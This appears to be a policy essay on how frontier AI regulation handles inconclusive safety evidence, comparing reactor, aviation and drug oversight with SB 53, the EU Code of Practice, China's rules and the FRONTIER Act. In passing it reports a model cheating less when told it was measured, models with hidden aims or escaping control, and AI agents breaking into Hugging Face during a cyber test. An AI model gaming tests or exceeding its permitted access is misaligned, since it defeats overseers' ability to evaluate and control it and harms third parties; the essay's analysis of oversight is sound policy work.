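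Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such software needs. By the 3/n rule, showing that software fails at most once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing, or more than 340 years on 1,000 computers running day and night.

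One way to reduce the testing is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence at such low failure rates. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

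Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If all someone knows about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can justify expecting a longer run, but it is hard to justify expecting one thousands of times longer. They point out that sometimes nobody knows how to demonstrate the required reliability, even if the software has it.

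Reactor engineers can calculate the risk of an accident from the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Developers can't do the same for a neural network, because its faults come from what it learned, and there are no measured failure rates for groups of its connections.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the product behaves the same way in tests as in use. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when a prompt mentioned measurement, which suggests that this assumption may fail for AI models. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 3,000 of 300,000 clean tests show how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A tester who does not know what share of the tests the model recognised cannot calculate a bound.

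An AI model that behaves differently when tested would present regulators with a problem they have met before. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars met the emissions limits in the laboratory but gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had noticed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Testers can likewise study an AI model in ordinary use, but nobody has a test as direct as an exhaust measurement for whether the model is secretly working against its users.

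### Conditions that help reviewers

Carpenter and Ezell examined what the FDA's system relies on and whether frontier AI offers the same. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse the product. Each makes the other more effective, because companies test carefully when they cannot sell a product without the results. A drug company also wants to keep the FDA's trust, since most of its future profits depend on drugs the agency has not yet approved. AI Now Institute adds that large technology companies often treat fines as an ordinary cost, which they could not do with a refusal.

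These incentives could work on AI companies too, but the reviewer's task would be harder in several ways:

| What helps the reviewer | Reactors, aircraft and drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | The approved design or molecule stays the same, or the maker reports changes | Developers update models, and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools |
| Known causes | Physics and biology explain many failures | Nobody can reliably predict behaviour from a model's internals |
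| Records of failure | Decades of accidents and side effects | Many smaller incidents, but no catastrophe to learn from |
| Measurable outcomes | Deaths, liver damage, radiation | Clear for a successful cyberattack, unclear for hidden aims |
| Visible development | Trials and building sites are hard to hide | Large training runs need large data centres, but later changes may not |

A stable product matters partly because it lets a regulator combine evidence. Thousands of patients' experiences with a drug are all evidence about the same molecule. If a hundred companies have each modified a model, an incident with one company's version may be weak evidence about the others. The law could help by defining which changes create a new product, as it already does for drugs. But a strict definition would make the regulator review a great many minor updates, and a loose one would let dangerous changes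 escape review.

Drugs are also easier to contain during development than AI models, which are ready to use if stolen. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will take it and use it.

Carpenter and Ezell consider unknown risks an even bigger obstacle. Drug reviewers have a good idea of what might go wrong, and know to check the liver, for example. For AI, nobody can list all the dangers, let alone give each a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers' attacks on AI systems to the stress tests that regulators run on financial companies. Both explore dangers that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

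The lack of staff and paperwork is easier to fix. In 2022, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, who had hundreds of regular indicators for each bank. Few companies can afford to train the largest AI models, so a regulator could watch those companies closely. That would change if cheaper methods let many smaller groups build dangerous models.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. In 1906 the US government could only act against drugs already on sale, and it began reviewing them beforehand in the 1930s, after better science and a series of crises had made that possible. AI regulators might likewise begin with reporting requirements and learn from incidents, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society may not recover from the worst ones. Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators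 all learned a great deal from deadly disasters, but society survived those disasters and could write better rules afterward.

### When reviewers missed the danger

Reviewers have also failed in industries where these conditions hold. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet.

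Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. He called the way the actual safety case was produced a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not tell the Ministry of Defence this when it presented the work. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

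The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX was a failure of delegated checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its designers specified, so checking the code against the specification would have found nothing wrong. The specification had MCAS rely on a single sensor at a time and assumed that pilots would respond quickly.

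In 2020, a US House committee investigating the Boeing 737 MAX crashes reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault, although federal guidance assumed pilots would respond in four. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and did not tell the agency. After the first crash, an FAA analysis suggested that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

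Neither failure came from a shortage of scientific knowledge. A regulator with enough independent staff and full access to the company's records could probably have prevented both, and a law can provide that staff and access. They would not be enough for AI, because the regulator would also face questions that nobody can yet answer. The FAA's decision after the first crash also shows that evidence of danger does not help much if the regulator gives the company the benefit of the doubt.

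### The argument over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite the complacency that Haddon-Cave found. Because of confirmation bias, engineers asked to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. Leveson proposed that engineers instead start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out how the system could cause each one, early enough to change the design.

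Defenders of safety cases reply that the writers of a good one must already record doubts and answer them. For example, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote counter-cases against its conclusion. Defenders also say that a hazard analysis can be as careless as the Nimrod safety case, and that a list of hazards does not explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. These replies are fair, but a company under pressure to release a product has little reason to look for its most damaging doubts. A regulator could require Leveson's kind of analysis and then a safety case based on it.

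Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but rename it a "risk case", to remind its writers to look for risks. AI safety researchers have since suggested that regulators read a risk case alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper by safety researchers at the University of York, points out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

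The paper's more basic criticism is that most AI safety cases are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because its developer has tested it and found no serious problem. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the product goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful choices at every step, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the evidence. For an AI model, the equivalent choices would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a type of model whose reasoning people cannot read.

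Some of the arguments also have structural gaps. One published outline gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Other researchers propose a separate safety case for each stage of training, although a decision at one stage can create a danger that appears only at another.

The York researchers argue that the main reason to adopt safety cases for AI is their success in industries such as nuclear power. That record no longer supports their use if AI developers drop the methods that made them work there. A regulator could fix much of this problem by requiring developers to begin the safety case before training. It would still be harder to write than one for an engine. A designer can calculate how much stress a thicker blade will bear, but a developer who removes texts about viruses from the training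 data has to test the finished model to find out how much information about viruses it can still provide.

### Nuclear licensing under pressure from AI

Some AI researchers cite nuclear licensing as a model, but AI companies' demand for electricity has become a reason to speed up that licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf write in an AI Now report that the companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and building a plant often takes 10 to 20 years.

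In February 2025 the White House put the NRC and other independent agencies under closer supervision. An executive order that May required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, whether or not the design had a safety record. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even a small dose of radiation carries some risk. Guerra and Khlaaf call this a political rejection of a scientific consensus, and warn that such deadlines push regulators to cut corners.

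Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans to have language models draft licensing documents. In one Microsoft proposal, a user shows a model a table from one project and asks for a similar table for a project in Pennsylvania. Like Barrett and colleagues, they worry about documents that nobody has thought through, because writing them is how an operator comes to understand the plant. They also doubt the models are accurate enough, but some of their evidence is about 2024 models and is now out of date. Their argument about understanding would hold even if the models made no mistakes, because an operator who never worked through the hazards may not know what to do in an emergency.

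The NRC continued to speed up its procedures in 2026. In October it set out to finish most contested licensing hearings in about a year, without changing the safety standards for applicants, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Such hearings had often taken several years. Two weeks later the agency announced that its independent committee of reactor experts would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This may be a sensible use of the experts' time, since a reactor much like one that has run safely for decades needs less attention. Regulators could rarely save time this way with frontier AI, because each new model may differ from the last in important ways.

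Political and commercial pressure does not always weaken a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug rules, once looser than American ones, later became stricter. But AI companies can invoke the race with China, and an AI regulator would not have decades of agreed standards to rely on.

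## What current and proposed rules do when the evidence is inconclusive

A regulator that cannot tell whether a model is safe must still either let people use it or stop them. No American statute in force makes a developer prove a frontier model safe before releasing it. The European Union asks developers to determine for themselves that the risks are acceptable, while China asks them to convince the government, mainly that the model will not produce forbidden content.

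| Rule | What the developer must show | When | Who reviews it | If nobody can tell whether the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | That it has a published safety framework and follows it | Continuously, with a report at each release | State officials, who can sue | The release goes ahead |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | A new state office | The release goes ahead |
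| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors and the state | The release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | That it has good reasons to judge the risks acceptable | Before release | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | The developer should wait, but makes that judgment itself |
| China's rules on generative AI | That the service passes content and security tests | Before it opens to the public | The internet regulator | The launch waits |

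### How American states moved from proof to disclosure

The first draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was close to affirmative safety. Before training a very large model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill many people. If the developer could not, for example because the evidence was inconclusive, it could still train the model but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down and follow a written safety plan. If it could, it was exempt from these precautions after certifying a positive safety determination to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

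Legislators had dropped this scheme by August. The final bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general would have enforced the prohibition in court, where the side that sues normally has the burden of proof. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people would use them.

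SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no such prohibition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. This is a sensible way to learn about the risks, but companies can keep releasing models in the meantime.

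California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking one. They graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The law gives companies a reason to write this way, because a company that carries on when it cannot show safety risks a fine if it promised to stop, but faces little risk if it only promised to consider stopping.

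New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

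Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can catch a company that misdescribes its own practices, but a developer can release a model without a favourable audit.

### Europe's self-assessment and China's entrance exam

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply. Under its safety chapter, a company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, adds a margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if the model meets those criteria. The company also sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

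A signatory that cannot tell whether the risks are acceptable should therefore hold the model back. This brings the Code closer to a burden of proof than any of the American laws. But the company applies criteria it wrote itself and can release the model without the AI Office's approval. From August 2026, the Act's timetable allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, impose fines and order a company to withdraw the model. But to use these powers, the Commission must build a case against a model that people may already be using.

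The Code also asks companies to bring in independent evaluators, but a company that has searched early and found nobody qualified can go ahead without an outside evaluation. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not stop the release, even though it is a reason for uncertainty.

China has required proof before release since August 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

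If the regulator is not satisfied, the company must wait to launch. The rule is far from a ban, since companies had registered 346 services by March 2025. The regulator can handle so many because it chose a claim that people can check by reading a model's answers. Much of the test concerns political and illegal content. A 90% pass rate would also offer little assurance against a disaster that needs to happen only once. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model and uses it only internally.

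### Suspension by letter

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market without a law written for the purpose. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that foreign nationals would need US approval to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws, which usually govern transfers of sensitive technology. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In a statement quoted in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

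Anthropic lost access to its market even though there was no published standard it could try to meet. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the government's justifications questionable and urged Congress to pass a law. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, predicted that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models". Much of that delay would come from unpredictability. A strict approval rule with known criteria would also cause delays, but companies could start collecting the evidence early.

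The administration then worked on a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the scheme was nearly final at the end of July, but that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear. Hess also questioned whether the scheme was truly voluntary, a reasonable doubt so soon after the June order. The White House finished the framework in early August. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* describes tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks or get past protections for intellectual property. Passing these tests would be little evidence about a model's biological weapons risk or hidden aims.

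On September 29 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

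### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the government formal power to stop a model. It would divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government.

The bill's rules for developers would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether it controls catastrophic risks well enough. The verifier would see unredacted records, report at least every six months and cover models used only internally. A company would meet the standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no maximum probability of disaster, so a verifier could approve a dangerous model if its expected benefits were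 very large.

If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a remedy and then gives an opinion on the company's response. Regulations might make some remedies compulsory, but an unfavourable opinion does not automatically stop the model. If the verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

At that point the burden of proof moves to the government. The procedure would run like this:

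1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and suspends the model for up to 45 days. In an emergency, the company need not receive a warning first.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must decide within 30 days.
3. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding. The new order lasts 90 days and is renewable only with a new finding.
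4. A court can overturn the final order if it is arbitrary, unlawful or an abuse of discretion.

The model stays off the market during the dispute. If the evidence is still too inconclusive after 45 days for the Secretary to make the finding, the suspension ends, and the Secretary cannot impose another one on the same facts.

How often the government could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that definition covers a model with a real chance of causing a disaster in two years, because the risk is already present. But a court might use the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require the disaster itself to be close.

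The bill would also let companies continue without a verifier if nobody knows how to verify advanced AI, which bears directly on the relocation objection. Before licensing a verifier, the Commerce Department must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the required level of safety. Without a workable method, an honest official could not make that finding, so no verifiers would be licensed. The duty to hire one would then not take effect, because it begins only a year after the department has licensed the first verifier with room for clients. Under a true burden of proof, the lack of a method would count against the developer.

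The verification rules also leave out companies with no revenue, so a laboratory could spend $10 billion of its investors' money on a model for its own research and not be covered. The Secretary could still suspend the model, but would have no verifier inside the company to give a warning.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the suspension power. The Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, a provision aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

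### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 the news site *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

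The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block the model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

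Suppose an evaluator reports that a model may be able to help with a biological weapon, but says it needs another month of tests to be sure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model during those tests. Under Anthropic's draft, people could keep using the model until a judge was convinced, so the evaluator's uncertainty would help the company.

In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and said the harm thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He also promised to revise the wording on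 state laws. Mowshowitz answered that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent.

Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse after the June order. But a short suspension followed by a prompt hearing would protect it from a capricious official almost as well as a trial before any suspension, and would protect the public much better. An official who keeps threatening suspensions to get something else from a company is a harder problem, because courts can review orders but rarely see threats that companies gave in to.

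The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's published proposals. In June the company had called for evaluators with no financial ties to developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. In the leaked draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer as long as the amount did not depend on the result. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. But the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so regulators could not tighten the rules as testing improved.

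A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes closer to requiring proof of safety before release. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models before they reach the market, and developers would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would not by itself require the models to pass.

### When a company promises to stop

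Before any of these laws existed, the strictest default was voluntary. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Calvin charges that Anthropic thereby abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

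Anthropic reasons that a careful developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility in an exchange covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse.

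This argument depends on a large assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If one stops, the total chance of a disaster falls from about 4.9% to 3.9%. Staying in the race is then safer only if the company's example reduces the risk from each of the others by about a quarter. That is possible, especially if the example leads to good laws, but the leaked draft made it harder to believe.

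Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. Laws like SB 53 enforce a company's own published framework, so companies have an incentive to put their most demanding promises in a different document. Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies were weakening their commitments without a clear justification, and that some companies defined acceptable risk relative to what competitors were doing. If every company does that, they can all lower their standards together.

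These promises would be more useful as law. A company that has to stop while its rivals continue loses customers and influence, but a law would apply the same default to every company.

### Whether the reviewers exist

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand frontier models. Agencies may need fairly few of them. METR's eleven-week study of AI research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If a review every six months covered ten questions of that size, each company would need about 11 full-time reviewers, and six companies would need about 65.

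Few people have the right skills, however, and AI companies want to hire them too. *Trust but Verify* had three contributors who have since moved to AI companies or government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, Dean Ball, who argued against Tegmark in the debate on superintelligence, has gone to OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Movement in both directions spreads knowledge, but a reviewer who hopes for a job at a company may not want to fail its model. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and enforcement was only part of their work.

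Most of the American proposals rely on private reviewers paid by the developers. Lorica compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from banks and gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards. The FRONTIER Act tries to control the conflict of interest through licences, disclosure of funding and an annual government study of the reviewers' independence. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. But victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

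The rules differ just as widely in the access they provide. The FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to a company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and the European Commission can demand access to a model. California's rules depend largely on what companies write down. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can decline to give access, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release.

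Even with enough staff and full access, reviewers would lack good methods for some questions. In its critique of OpenAI's federal plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or self-improving AI, or even dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Under the plan, a federal testing centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was evaluating. This risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A regulator could hardly develop the methods without the companies, which know the most about their models, but it could let the companies' opponents test the methods too.

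*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Reviewers can check compliance with a rule about who may access a model's weights much more easily than they can check a claim about the model's goals. The state laws mostly require the easier kind of evidence. This is one reason they are workable, but it also means they leave open the hardest question, which is what goals a model has.

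### The cost of each default

A rule that blocks models in doubtful cases will keep some safe ones from people who need them. It may also protect the largest companies from competition. Eleven reviewers are a minor expense for a company with $5 billion in revenue but could double the staff of a small start-up. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by exempting smaller companies from verification. But the exemption is based on a company's size and sales, and a small company might still build something dangerous as methods become cheaper.

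Developers might also move to a country with looser rules for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. A government with a large market can discourage this by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does. That works poorly for a company that uses its model internally and sells nothing, and a national rule cannot stop a foreign government from training its own model.

In the United States, requiring advance approval also faces a constitutional objection. When an AI policy group proposed a licensing bill in 2024, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, dismissed this as the complaint one would expect from Cato, but it deserves a better answer because the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that the censor must carry the burden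 of proof and go to court promptly. If judges treated the release of a model as speech, they might object to placing the burden on developers, though they could instead treat a model as a product that does things in the world.

A rule that lets models go ahead in doubtful cases does less harm than one that blocks them, until a dangerous model arrives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. No rule about public release would have applied, because this happened in a test. The incident also suggests a problem with high thresholds for harm. A government that is allowed to act only against an imminent billion-dollar disaster has to ignore smaller failures or argue that they are signs of a larger one to come.

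Blocking a model in doubtful cases is easiest to justify as a short suspension for more testing. If a newer model usually replaces the current one after a year, users lose about 12% of the model's useful life to a 45-day suspension. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dangerous release does 1,000 times as much harm as a safe release does good, and that the extra tests would catch half of dangerous models. The suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1 in 4,000, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a permanent ban.

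If the extra tests can't detect anything, the suspension only delays the same decision, and the law needs a default outcome for when it ends. Forty-five days may well be too short, since METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and its main estimate was still very uncertain.
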